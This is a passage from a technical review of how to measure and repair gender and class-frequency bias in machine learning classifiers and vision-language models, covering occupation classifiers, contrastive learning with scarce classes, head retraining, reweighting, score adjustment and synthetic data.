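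It is also unclear whether the closeness affects anyone. The women attorneys' low ratio was not matched by errors in the occupation classifier, though the classifier did tend to mistake women surgeons for dentists. Maity and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses only the features most relevant to occupation, while the ratio uses all of them. The ratio is a poor guide even for a site that lists "similar candidates", because such a list depends on each person's nearest neighbours rather than group averages. An auditor of such a site would do better to count how many paralegals appear in the lists for women attorneys and for men attorneys.

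### When internal associations and outputs disagree

A newer method compares the two directly. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. They generated more than 800 pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with faces hidden and no visible sign of gender.

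Their score maps the model's vector for each small patch of a picture into the same space as the model's word vectors, finds the 20 closest words from a balanced list of male and female terms, and records which gender is more common among them. The score for the whole picture is the average over the patches with the strongest signal.

When the researchers asked for a description, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When they required a guess, the answer was usually "male", even for jobs that women dominate. Women are 92% of hairdressers in the US, but the models labeled 88% to 97% of the pictures of hairdressers "male". For babysitters, the vectors leaned female, but most of the guesses were male. The female signal was strongest in the network's middle layers and faded before the output.

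An auditor who looked only at the vectors would have reported that these models associate babysitters with women, but would have reported the opposite from the forced guesses alone. Users who asked for a description would mostly have seen neither. These models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently, but the auditor still has to test the kind of question that users ask.

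Finding an association inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by replacing a model's internal values and measuring how much the answer changes. In InstructBLIP, the layers that process the picture contributed almost nothing to gender bias when the question named an occupation, but they were the main contributor when it didn't.

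### Which errors people experience as harmful

Researchers cannot tell from outputs or vectors how people react. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied people's reactions using photo-search software that sometimes finds objects that aren't there. They distinguish experiential harm (people report feeling bad) from pragmatic harm (people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group change).

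They first asked 80 people in the US which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with women or men. Each participant judged only some of the objects. More than half of those asked saw a stereotype in 13 of the objects, such as handbags, which 21 of 23 people linked with women. Nobody saw one in 18 others, including keyboards, which earlier researchers had treated as stereotypically male. An auditor's own intuitions about what counts as a stereotype are therefore a poor basis for a test.

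Next, 600 people saw a mock page of search results with five correct pictures and three wrong ones. Each person's wrong pictures showed either women listed under "oven", men listed under "oven", or women listed under "bowl", which carries no stereotype. The researchers also ran a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes. They then measured participants' views of women and had them tag and caption new pictures. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant differences in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

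People did find some errors more harmful than others. In two further experiments, participants rated how harmful errors were, from 0 (not at all) to 9. The table shows how much higher they rated errors that reinforce a stereotype. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Reinforcing errors compared with | Participants | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors | 100 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18* |
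| Errors that violate a stereotype | 100 | 0.28* | 0.73 | −0.16* |
| Neutral errors | 300 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Errors that violate a stereotype | 300 | about 0* | 0.25 | −0.34 |

The second experiment used a wider range of objects and asked about specific feelings, such as being upset or ashamed. Women again rated errors that reinforced a stereotype as worse, but men were more bothered by errors that violated one. The men's response was largely due to objects that people wear. Participants of both genders, and men especially, disliked seeing items such as lipstick wrongly attributed to a man. Wang and colleagues think this may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and argue that developers should give such reactions less weight.

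Their argument is reasonable, but it means a survey can't determine which errors are harmful. Someone has to decide which complaints deserve weight, and an auditor who discounts some of them should explain why and publish the full ratings.

The lack of a measured effect on beliefs is weak evidence of safety, because participants saw one page of results in one sitting, and worries about representation harm mostly concern years of exposure. Earlier studies of image searches for occupations found small changes in people's estimates of how many women do a job. The average differences in ratings were also modest, at most about one point out of nine. The participants were mostly white, English-speaking and recruited online, and few, if any, were non-binary. The experiments did not test occupation tags, so an auditor can't assume that women doctors would react to "nurse" as these women reacted to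 "oven".

### Why practitioners leave published instruments unused

Companies rarely use the instruments that researchers publish. In the 12 interviews behind *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, no more than two interviewees used any one instrument, and every interviewee had rejected at least one. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier report on the same interviews, reports that 11 of the 12 had concerns about validity, such as wrong labels or competing definitions of the harm. Eleven also found the instruments too general for their product, and six worried that models had already seen the public test questions in training.

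One interviewee examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detection software and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. The same interviewee pointed out that after a test produces a number, you still have to decide when it indicates a problem. Some interviewees gave low priority to harms they didn't know how to fix, which suggests that companies may measure the harms that are easiest to fix rather than the worst ones.

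Interviewees said that even a good instrument may go unused because of restrictive data licences, rules against sending customers' data to outside tools, or a lack of time to search for existing tests. Few interviewees considered reliability (whether a test gives similar results when repeated), perhaps because most instruments had already failed on validity.

Twelve participants are too few to show how common these problems are. The researchers emailed 73 strangers and got only one interview, so the people who took part were probably unusually interested in the subject or unusually frustrated. But their complaints match the flaws in the instruments. For example, a company that adopted the gender distance ratio would get a score of 0.94 and have no published guidance on whether to act on it.

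### What would make a measurement valid

A measurement is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. To check this, auditors first need a definition specific enough to show when a measurement is wrong. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) compares earlier definitions of erasure, including one by Dev and colleagues that describes it as a lack of "adequate representation". An auditor who applies this definition to pictures of doctors has to decide what share of women would be adequate, and whether to base that share on the current workforce, an equal split or something else.

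A measure should also detect what it is meant to measure when that is present, and detect nothing when it is absent. Marin-Llobet and colleagues checked this with matching scenes. Their score was close to zero for an empty kitchen, shifted toward male when they added a man, and shifted toward female when they added a woman. Shuffling the gender labels on their word list removed 98% of the signal. The gender distance ratio has had no comparable test. One test could randomly divide women attorneys' biographies into two groups, assign each an invented "occupation", and measure how far the ratio is from 1 when the groups don't systematically differ.

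Different methods of measuring the same bias should roughly agree. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict gender from the vectors, and its results had a correlation of 0.52 with their score. This is moderate support, because two measures of the same thing would ideally agree more closely. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of generative models for each using one task to test one kind of bias, which makes such comparisons impossible. The paper tests nine kinds of bias across several tasks.

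The most demanding requirement is that a score predict something that matters outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this standard, called ecological validity, to questionnaires about sexism and racism that psychologists designed for people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that a model's questionnaire answers often fail to predict how it behaves in conversation. It also cites a more successful test, of a model's word associations, whose results had a correlation above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote.

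The auditor's claim determines what a score has to predict. If the claim is that a photo library stereotypes women doctors, the score should predict how often users see the tag "nurse" on pictures of these doctors, and people who know the stereotype should recognise it in a sample of those tags. If the claim is that the tags upset women doctors, the auditor has to ask them. To test whether the tags change users' beliefs about women in medicine, researchers have to show some users the current tags and others corrected ones for months, then compare the two groups' beliefs at the end.

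## Finding how much allocation harm comes from the learned representation

An auditor who finds that a classifier misses most paralegals doesn't know whether the errors come from the learned representation or the classifier head. The distinction matters for repair because a developer can often retrain a head quickly, but retraining the network beneath it is expensive and affects every other product that uses its vectors.

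Maity and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is the scarcity of a class, the intermediate step is the learned representation, and the effect is the rise in errors. They call these errors allocation harms. Misclassifying an automobile as a truck doesn't harm the automobile, so the experiment serves as a model of what could happen to paralegals.

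### Three classifiers

The experiment uses the SimCLR networks trained on CIFAR10, either on all the pictures or with one class cut to 1%. The researchers froze each network, so that its vectors could no longer change, and trained a linear head on labelled pictures. For automobiles, this gives three classifiers:

| Classifier | Automobiles used to train the network | Automobiles used to train the head |
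|---|---|---|
| Balanced | All | All |
| Mixed | 1% | All |
| Scarce | 1% | 1% |

Let $e$ be the share of automobiles that a classifier labels "truck". Then

$$\underbrace{e_{\text{scarce}}-e_{\text{balanced}}}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{e_{\text{mixed}}-e_{\text{balanced}}}_{\text{indirect effect}}+\underbrace{e_{\text{scarce}}-e_{\text{mixed}}}_{\text{direct effect}}$$

The total effect is the damage when automobiles are scarce at both stages. The indirect effect measures the damage from the features (the numbers in the vectors) by comparing the balanced and mixed classifiers, which differ only in their networks. The direct effect measures the damage from the head by comparing the mixed and scarce classifiers, which share a network.

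Scarcity raised the share of automobiles labelled "truck" by 79.8 percentage points. About 8% of this increase (6.2 points) came through the features, and the other 92% arose in the head.

This split depends on the order of the comparisons. Measuring what the features add under a scarce head would require a fourth classifier, with a balanced network and a scarce head. Suppose the balanced, mixed and scarce classifiers mislabel 5%, 11% and 85% of automobiles, and the fourth mislabels 70%. Scarce features then add 6 points under a balanced head but 15 under a scarce one. Maity and colleagues did not report the fourth classifier, so their 8% applies only to features measured under a balanced head.

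### A head trained on seven or eight automobiles

CIFAR10's test set has 1,000 pictures of each class. The researchers trained the heads on a random 75% of the set and tested them on the rest. A balanced head therefore trained on about 750 pictures of automobiles, and a scarce head trained on 1% of that, or seven or eight.

Each vector from this type of network has 512 numbers, so a head can easily fit coincidences in so few examples. The direct effect therefore combines a preference for common classes with a severe shortage of examples. The bell-curve model used earlier for attorneys and paralegals gives a rough idea of how much the preference matters. A classifier that recognises 93% of a class at equal frequencies would recognise 49% when the other class is 100 times as common, if it had both curves exactly right. Recognition of automobiles was much worse than that, so the shortage of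 examples probably caused a good part of the damage.

The 8% is therefore a poor guide to other classifiers. An occupation classifier trained on *Bias in Bios* has more than 1,000 paralegals to learn from, so its head may cause a smaller share of the errors. The share also depends on the developer's choices. If the developer balances the head, all the remaining extra error comes from the features.

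### Accuracy lost through the features alone

With a balanced head, scarce features still reduced accuracy on the scarce class by at least 7.9 percentage points in each of the three similar pairs (automobiles and trucks, airplanes and ships, deer and horses). The loss was largest for deer, at 15.5 points.

The features' largest effect on any single kind of error in these pairs was 6.2 points, for automobiles misclassified as trucks. Confusion with horses can therefore account for at most 40% of the deer's loss. A network that has seen only 50 deer may be worse at telling them from many other things, so the indirect effect measures all the damage to the features, not just the drift towards a similar class.

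The SimSiam networks showed larger effects through the features. The table gives the rise in confusion with the other class of the pair, in percentage points:

| Pair | First class scarce | Second class scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile and truck | 14.5 | 6.1 |
| Airplane and ship | 11.1 | 7.2 |
| Deer and horse | 7.5 | 3.9 |

These errors don't follow the RH ratio, which compares the distance between two classes before and after examples are cut. Scarce automobiles moved less towards trucks under SimSiam than under SimCLR (RH ratios of 0.83 and 0.78), yet SimSiam's features caused more than twice as much confusion. Under SimSiam, deer and automobiles moved about equally, but the features caused almost twice as much confusion for automobiles.

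Maity and colleagues conclude that developers cannot completely remove allocation harm without repairing the features. Their results support this for the linear heads they tested, since a balanced head left all of these classes worse off. The conclusion is too strong as a general claim, because they did not try more flexible heads or much larger labelled sets. A developer could shift the boundary until the classifier recognised as many automobiles as before, but it would then mislabel more trucks. Balancing the head still prevented more than nine-tenths of the extra truck errors, so it is the obvious first thing to try.

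### Retraining only the head

The main evidence for blaming the head comes from image classifiers trained with labels. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained a network on ImageNet-LT, an unbalanced version of ImageNet whose 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 pictures each. They then froze the network and retrained the head, drawing equally from every class. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, by the number of training pictures per class:

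| Training | Over 100 | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and head together, ordinary sampling | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Network and head together, balanced sampling | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Ordinary training, then network and head retrained | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary training, then head alone retrained | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

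Retraining the head alone worked best overall and for the rarest classes. The original head had longer weight vectors for common classes, which gave those classes a larger region of the space. Shortening these vectors, with no further training, worked about as well as retraining and reached 49.4% accuracy overall.

Kang and colleagues suggest that imbalance might not be a problem for learning good features. But they compared ways of sampling the same unbalanced set of pictures, and no sampling method can add pictures that the dataset lacks. Testing their suggestion would require training a network on a balanced dataset of similar size. After the repair, the rarest classes remained more than 34 points behind the most common ones, and we can't tell from the experiment whether poor features or too few examples for the new head caused this gap.

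Newer methods have narrowed the gap between rare and common classes without closing it. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) corrected for class frequency while training the whole model, then retrained the head on balanced batches. They tested this on a version of CIFAR10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Accuracy on the rare classes was 53.4% with ordinary training, 62.2% with the method of Kang and colleagues and 70.2% with the new method, compared with 87.3% on the common classes. Retraining the head improved accuracy on the rare classes in all eight comparisons, although it reduced overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT.

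Some recent critics argue that the features need improving too. *Long-tailed Medical Diagnosis with Relation-aware Representation Learning and Iterative Classifier Calibration* (2025) objects that the first stage still learns biased features for rare classes, and that resampling in the second stage adds no new examples. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) compares class activation maps, which show the parts of a picture that count towards a label, from networks trained on balanced and unbalanced versions of CIFAR100. The maps were very similar for common classes but differed substantially for rare ones, so a shortage of examples evidently changes which parts of a picture a model uses. But the maps usually combine the features with the head's weights, so they can't show which of the two changed.

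### Rare groups within a class

The head may also be the cause when a classifier fails on a rare group within a common class, such as women surgeons. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied a similar problem with Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A network trained on these pictures was only 73.8% accurate on its worst group, where the background didn't match the bird. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds.

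The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but its head gave too much weight to the background. To correct this, the researchers retrained the head on a small set with equal numbers from every group. By analogy, a classifier that relies on "he" to identify surgeons may still have the information it needs to recognise the women. The result may not hold everywhere. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the same method to medical data and found that it could help the worst-performing group but left the model susceptible to misleading cues.

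Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why retraining the head sometimes seemed to work even with an unbalanced retraining set. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 1 in 20 to equal, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining generally helped only when its data was better balanced than the original data, so an auditor who retrains the head on a random sample of the developer's unbalanced data could wrongly conclude that the features are at fault. On Waterbirds and on a set of online comments classified with BERT, the retrained models' worst-group accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with that of whole models trained at the same ratio. This supports blaming the head in a text model as well as in image models, at least for rare groups.

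### Whether upstream bias survives fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a pretrained network on their own labels instead of freezing it, and this changes its features. The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that the original model's biases survive fine-tuning. It mostly concerns social associations, such as nurses with women, rather than the effects of a shortage of examples, but it raises the same question about where a repair should start.

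In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing bias in a pretrained language model may not help after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data is more promising. They also found that pretrained models can still pass on prejudices. A result from Baksi and colleagues supports this last point. Fine-tuning BERT on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation left its gender gaps unchanged. When they started from random weights and deleted gendered words from the biographies, the gaps almost disappeared, though a model that has learned less may show smaller gaps anyway.

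Other work is more favourable to upstream repairs. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that these repairs show promise as an efficient way to reduce bias in fine-tuned models. The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends them, relying on that study.

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) found no reliable link between bias in CLIP models before and after further training. They took ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different bias, connected each to the same language model through a small trainable network, and had the combined systems caption pictures and answer questions about them. None of the 28 correlations between earlier and later bias was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach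 about 0.65 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate link.

Their explanation is that the connecting networks made the ten sets of vectors much more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.940 to 0.994. CLIP stayed frozen, so a flexible layer trained on enough data can apparently even out many differences between features. This is another reason to doubt that a linear head shows the limit of what developers can repair, although no later layer can restore information that the features lack.

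Differences between models in how well they recognise each class seem to last longer. Chen and colleagues compared three CLIP-style models trained on different data. Before fine-tuning, their accuracy on the same class of scene photographs differed by 10 to 12 points on average. After fine-tuning on the same photographs, it still differed by 3 to 4 points, with or without a correction for class frequency.

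### Why the biographies have no such split

Maity and colleagues could not run the mediation analysis on *Bias in Bios* because they had no balanced network for comparison, which is also why they couldn't calculate RH there. The dataset has only 136 women rappers, so a version with the same number of women and men in all 28 occupations, and with all 56 groups the same size, could contain at most $136 \times 56 = 7{,}616$ biographies, less than 2% of the total. A network trained on so few might be worse just because the set is small. By contrast, cutting one class of CIFAR10 removed only a tenth of the pictures.

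A more limited version might work. Researchers could cut the attorneys to 1,767, to match the number of paralegals, and train one network. They could then cut the paralegals to about 96, which restores the original ratio, and train another. Comparing the two networks would measure the effect of scarcity on that pair during contrastive training, but not any effect of BERT's pretraining.

The researchers tested the weighting of the head. Giving equal weight to all occupations, and to women and men within each occupation, largely removed the confusion of interior designers with architects. Errors on paralegals decreased but did not disappear, and the gender gaps hardly changed. The effect of frequency on the head therefore explains much of the interior designers' problem. The remaining errors on paralegals could come from damaged features, or from biographies that even perfect features couldn't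 tell apart.

Distances and errors also disagree for women attorneys, whose vectors lie close to women paralegals' without matching errors. The head's formula shows how it can ignore features that affect the distance, as Maity and colleagues suggest it does. The head prefers "attorney" to "paralegal" when

$$(w_{\text{attorney}}-w_{\text{paralegal}})\cdot h + b_{\text{attorney}}-b_{\text{paralegal}}>0$$

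so any part of the vector $h$ at right angles to $w_{\text{attorney}}-w_{\text{paralegal}}$ has no effect on the choice. Suppose the first number in a vector records the job and the second records gendered wording. A woman attorney is at $(1, 2)$, a woman paralegal at $(-1, 2)$ and a man attorney at $(1, -2)$. The cosine distance between the two women is 0.4, and between the two attorneys it is 1.6. A head that reads only the first number still labels all three correctly.

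Class frequency also affects who is misclassified. The distance between attorneys and paralegals is the same in both directions, but a classifier mostly mistakes the rare class for the common one, as in the earlier bell-curve example. If women in the two jobs have similar vectors, most of the errors between them are therefore likely to be women paralegals, the rarer class, labeled as attorneys.

### A test that leaves the network unchanged

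Without retraining the network, an auditor can measure how much a better head would help. The auditor needs the network's vectors for labelled biographies that the developer held back from training, and the labels the deployed classifier gave the same people. If the developer won't share the vectors, the auditor can ask the developer to run the test.

1. Choose equal numbers of biographies from each occupation. To study women surgeons, also choose equal numbers of women and men within each occupation.
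2. Divide the biographies into five parts. Train a linear head on the vectors in four parts, test it on the fifth, and rotate until every biography has been tested once.
3. Train a control head on the same biographies, but weight each occupation by its share of the developer's training data. The difference between the two heads shows the effect of class frequency.
4. Repeat step 2 with half as many training examples. If the results are much worse, the full-sized head probably still has too few examples, and its remaining errors say little about the features.
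5. Repeat step 2 with vectors from a different model, as a substitute for the missing balanced network.

The results might look like this invented example:

| Vectors | Head | Paralegals recognised | Attorneys recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | Deployed | 14% | 97% |
| Deployed model | Control | 17% | 96% |
| Deployed model | Balanced | 60% | 78% |
| Second model | Balanced | 72% | 84% |

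Here equal weighting raises the paralegals' true positive rate by 43 points but lowers the attorneys' by 18. The auditor should report both rates, because a head can correctly label more paralegals just by assigning that label more often. The second model does better on both occupations, so the deployed model's vectors probably lack some information that would help distinguish the two. This doesn't prove that scarcity is the cause, since the two models may differ in size, design and training data.

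A rate of 60% measured on 442 paralegals has a margin of error of about 5 points, but for the 67 men among them the margin is about 12 points. For a quicker check, the auditor can average the vectors for each occupation and label each new biography with the occupation whose average is nearest. Kang and colleagues got 47.3% overall accuracy this way on ImageNet-LT, compared with 49.5% from a retrained head.

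## Choosing a repair and checking it against both harms

If a balanced head identifies most of the paralegals the deployed classifier missed, the developer can correct the head or its scores without changing the rest of the network. Otherwise, the developer probably has to change the vectors, which requires new data or new training.

### Collecting more examples

The most direct repair is to collect more biographies of paralegals. Adding about 4,750 to *Bias in Bios* would lower the ratio of attorneys to paralegals from 18.5:1 to 5:1. In the bell-curve example with $d = 2$, the same change in ratio raises the share of paralegals recognised from 32% to 58%. Someone has to find and label the new biographies, and if they all come from one law firms' directory, the classifier may learn to recognise the directory's writing style instead of the occupation.

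Collecting real examples adds information that the dataset lacked. If the developer then retrains the network, the new examples can improve the vectors as well as the head, which makes collection the most broadly useful repair for both harms.

Balanced data can still produce biased outputs, as Baksi and colleagues found when they fine-tuned BERT on equal numbers of biographies of women and men. Balancing the counts changes how often each group appears in the fine-tuning data, but not the content of the biographies, how people labelled them or what the model learned in pretraining.

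### Generating synthetic examples

Developers who can't find enough real examples can generate some. Jiang, Subedar and Tickoo (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification*, did this for a dataset of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. The largest class, ordinary moles, had 12,875 photographs, and the smallest, a benign growth called dermatofibroma, had 239. Their generator keeps the surrounding skin from a real photograph and fills in a new lesion of the chosen class. They generated enough images to make all the classes the same size, then tried filtering out those that looked unlike their class.

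| Training pictures | Dermatofibroma recognised | Moles recognised | Average over the eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.7% |
| Real and all synthetic | 89.7% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| Real and filtered synthetic | 88.0% | 79.3% | 80.2% |

Filtering improved results for moles but slightly worsened them for the rarest class. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a rare class gains so much from extra pictures that the benefit outweighs the harm from some bad ones. Two earlier generators averaged only 74%, so the choice of generator matters a lot.

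The evidence on text is less encouraging. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compares 11 ways of adding training texts on seven datasets, starting from 5,000 real texts each time. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right. The table shows results for two datasets of social media comments labelled by emotion.

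| Training texts | 13 emotions | 28 emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| With repeated real texts | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| With copies that have random punctuation | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| With the best set written by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.560 | 0.257 |

The method in the second row picks a point between the vectors of two texts in the same class and adds the real text nearest to it, so every added example is genuine and correctly labelled. Inoshita argues that the language model's texts often fall outside their intended class, so the classifier learns errors from them. Generating them was also slow. The most elaborate method took about an hour per run, while training the classifier took 13 seconds.

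Some of the improvement in every row may come from longer training. Adding texts doubled the dataset, but the number of passes over it stayed the same, so the classifier got twice as many updates. This would explain why random punctuation did almost as well as anything else.

The comparison may also be out of date. Replacing Llama with Qwen3-8B in the most elaborate method raised its score on 28 emotions from 0.229 to 0.281, which is not significantly different from the score for repeating real texts. Inoshita still concludes that the problem is the method, not the model, but this result suggests that better models could close the gap, and current ones are far stronger than either of these. Generated text also scored slightly higher when starting from only 500 or 1,000 real texts, although the differences were within the variation between runs.

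Repeating real texts did not help the rarest classes. Six of the 28 emotions, some with as few as three examples, still scored zero in every run. Classifiers trained with two of the generating methods occasionally recognised a few of them.

A generator can have the same trouble with rare classes as a classifier. Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORAL*, trained image generators on unbalanced data and found that the internal vectors of rare classes overlapped with those of common ones, so pictures of a rare class contained features of common classes. They reduced the overlap by adding a contrastive loss that separates the classes' vectors. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that a standard generator also produces near-copies of the few training pictures. *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (2025)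 notes that 1,000 identical prompts can return 1,000 very similar examples, and varies the prompts by adding different features to the label.

A generator trained on the site's own biographies might therefore write paralegal biographies that sound like attorneys' biographies, and training on them would teach the classifier to confuse the two jobs, which is the error they were meant to fix. It might also describe women and men differently, as in the experiment where training on a model's own biographies widened the gender gaps. Before using synthetic biographies, the developer should have someone who knows the job read a sample for each gender.

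### Resampling and reweighting

Resampling shows the model rare examples more often, or common ones less often. Fang and colleagues tested it on small pictures of clothing, with 6,000 pictures in each common class and six in each rare one. In their layer-peeled model, repeating each rare picture 1,000 times has the same effect as 6,000 different ones, so minority collapse disappears. In real networks, repetition raised accuracy on the rare classes from 20.3% to 57.2% in the best case, but only from 5.5% to 8.1% in the worst.

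The highest repetition rate never gave the best result. A network that sees the same six pictures 1,000 times probably memorises them, which separates the classes in training but doesn't help with new pictures. The published gains are also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best of four rates. They doubt that resampling alone can solve the problem.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, without changing the examples themselves. When Maity and colleagues gave women and men equal total weight within each occupation, the gender gaps shrank for nurses, DJs and models, but the classifier still recognised paralegals and interior designers poorly, as it had without any weighting. Giving all 56 combinations of occupation and gender equal weight largely fixed the errors on interior designers but only reduced those on paralegals.

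Reweighting adds almost no work if the developer is already training a head. But when all 56 combinations have equal weight, a male paralegal's biography counts about 75 times as much as a male attorney's, so a few odd biographies can move the boundary. Reweighting the head can reduce allocation harm and any stereotyped pattern in the labels, although it can't change the vectors.

It also has little effect on a model flexible enough to fit every training example. Menon and colleagues explain that a solution with zero training loss stays optimal whatever the weights, because there are no errors left to weight. They instead change the loss so that the model has to score a rare class well above a common one:

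$$\ell = \ln\Big[1+\sum_{y'\ne y}\Big(\frac{\pi_{y'}}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau} e^{f_{y'}(x)-f_y(x)}\Big]$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the score for the true class $y$, $\pi_y$ is that class's share of the training data, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. When the true class is paralegal and $\tau = 1$, the attorney term counts about 21 times as much as in the ordinary loss.

### Adjusting scores for class frequency

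A developer can make much the same correction after training, with no new data:

$$\text{adjusted score}_y(x) = f_y(x)-\tau\ln\pi_y$$

Maity and colleagues report that attorneys make up 8.3% of the training biographies and paralegals 0.4%, a ratio of about 21 to 1. With $\tau = 1$, the formula adds 2.49 to everyone's attorney score and 5.52 to everyone's paralegal score, so the paralegal score rises by 3.03 relative to the attorney score. If those are the only two plausible labels, the classifier now predicts "paralegal" whenever its original probability for that label was above 4.6%, instead of 50%.

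The drawback is more false positives. The table applies the formula to the bell-curve example with $d = 2$, for 2,075 attorneys and 100 paralegals.

| $\tau$ | Paralegals labelled "paralegal" | Attorneys labelled "paralegal" | Share of "paralegal" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 12 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 82 | 42% |
| 1 | 84 | 329 | 20% |

With the correction at full strength, four in five of the people a recruiter finds under "paralegal" would be attorneys. A site might reasonably prefer $\tau = 0.5$, which finds twice as many paralegals as using no correction and still returns a usable list.

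On standard image benchmarks, Menon and colleagues report these balanced errors, which average the error rates of all the classes:

| Method | CIFAR10, unbalanced version | iNaturalist (species of plants and animals) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% | 38.7% |
| Adjusted scores, $\tau = 1$ | 22.6% | 34.0% |
| Adjusted scores, best $\tau$ | 19.1% | 33.8% |
| Adjusted loss, $\tau = 1$ | 22.3% | 33.6% |

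These corrections are designed for settings where every class is equally common. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) adapts them to any expected mix of classes by adding $\ln(\pi^{\text{use}}_y/\pi_y)$ to each score, where $\pi^{\text{use}}_y$ is the share of class $y$ among the people the system will serve. For a site with five attorneys per paralegal, the "paralegal" score would rise by only 1.42 relative to the "attorney" score.

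The formula is exact only if the original scores are calibrated, meaning that labels the model gives a 20% probability are right 20% of the time. Neural networks' scores often aren't, which is one reason to tune $\tau$ on data held back from training. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that class counts can also be the wrong correction, because the model's learned bias toward each class may not match them, and estimates that bias from the model's predictions instead. The formula also assumes that paralegals on the site resemble those in the training data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a few examples of a rare class may not represent it well.

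Even after a perfect adjustment, the new scores are unsuitable as probabilities. If a biography has a true 20% chance of being a paralegal's, its adjusted score would be 84%. The developer should therefore keep the original scores for anything that displays or relies on probabilities.

Developers also have to avoid correcting twice. In the same example, applying the formula to a head that already gives the classes equal weight would label 70% of attorneys as paralegals.

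Score adjustment can reduce allocation harm when a search filters by label. It doesn't reduce that harm when a recruiter sorts everyone by paralegal score and reads the top ten, because adding the same number to every score leaves the order unchanged.

### Changing what contrastive training treats as similar

The vectors need a different repair. Maity and colleagues tested boosted contrastive learning, a 2022 method by Zhou and colleagues that needs no class labels. It tracks which pictures are hard for the network to learn and alters their copies more strongly, on the assumption that many of these pictures are rare.

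| Scarce class | Distance ratio, SimCLR | Distance ratio, boosted | Accuracy still lost through the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles | 0.78 | 0.83 | 5.3 points |
| Trucks | 0.83 | 0.90 | 3.7 points |

A ratio of 1 would mean that scarcity had not moved the two classes closer together. With plain SimCLR, each class had lost at least 7.9 points through the features, so the method recovered at least a third of the loss for automobiles and half for trucks. This is a real improvement, but the researchers call removing the rest an open problem.

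Their theory also suggests giving the rare class more weight in the contrastive loss, or performing "surgery" on connectivity, which means changing which examples the training links as similar. In the earlier three-block example, shrinking one block to 1% of the data directed 96% of its pull towards the similar block. Weighting the shrunken block's samples as if they were a third of the data would bring this back to 33%. Cutting links alone would achieve the same result only if the developer reduced the probability of a link from 0.4 to about 0.008. A smaller cut would prevent a complete merger, since the blocks never merged at a link probability of 0.1.

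With photographs, a developer could cut links by avoiding crops that show only a wheel. The paper cites a similar approach by Ma and colleagues (2021), which compares each example only with others from the same protected group. If training compares women's biographies only with other women's, the network gains little from encoding gender.

Both options require group labels, which most contrastive datasets lack. A recruiting site does have occupation labels, so it could treat all paralegals as similar. But Nguyen and colleagues' theory implies that rare classes can merge when positive pairs always share a class. The developer should therefore check that the representations of paralegals haven't moved closer to those of other rare occupations.

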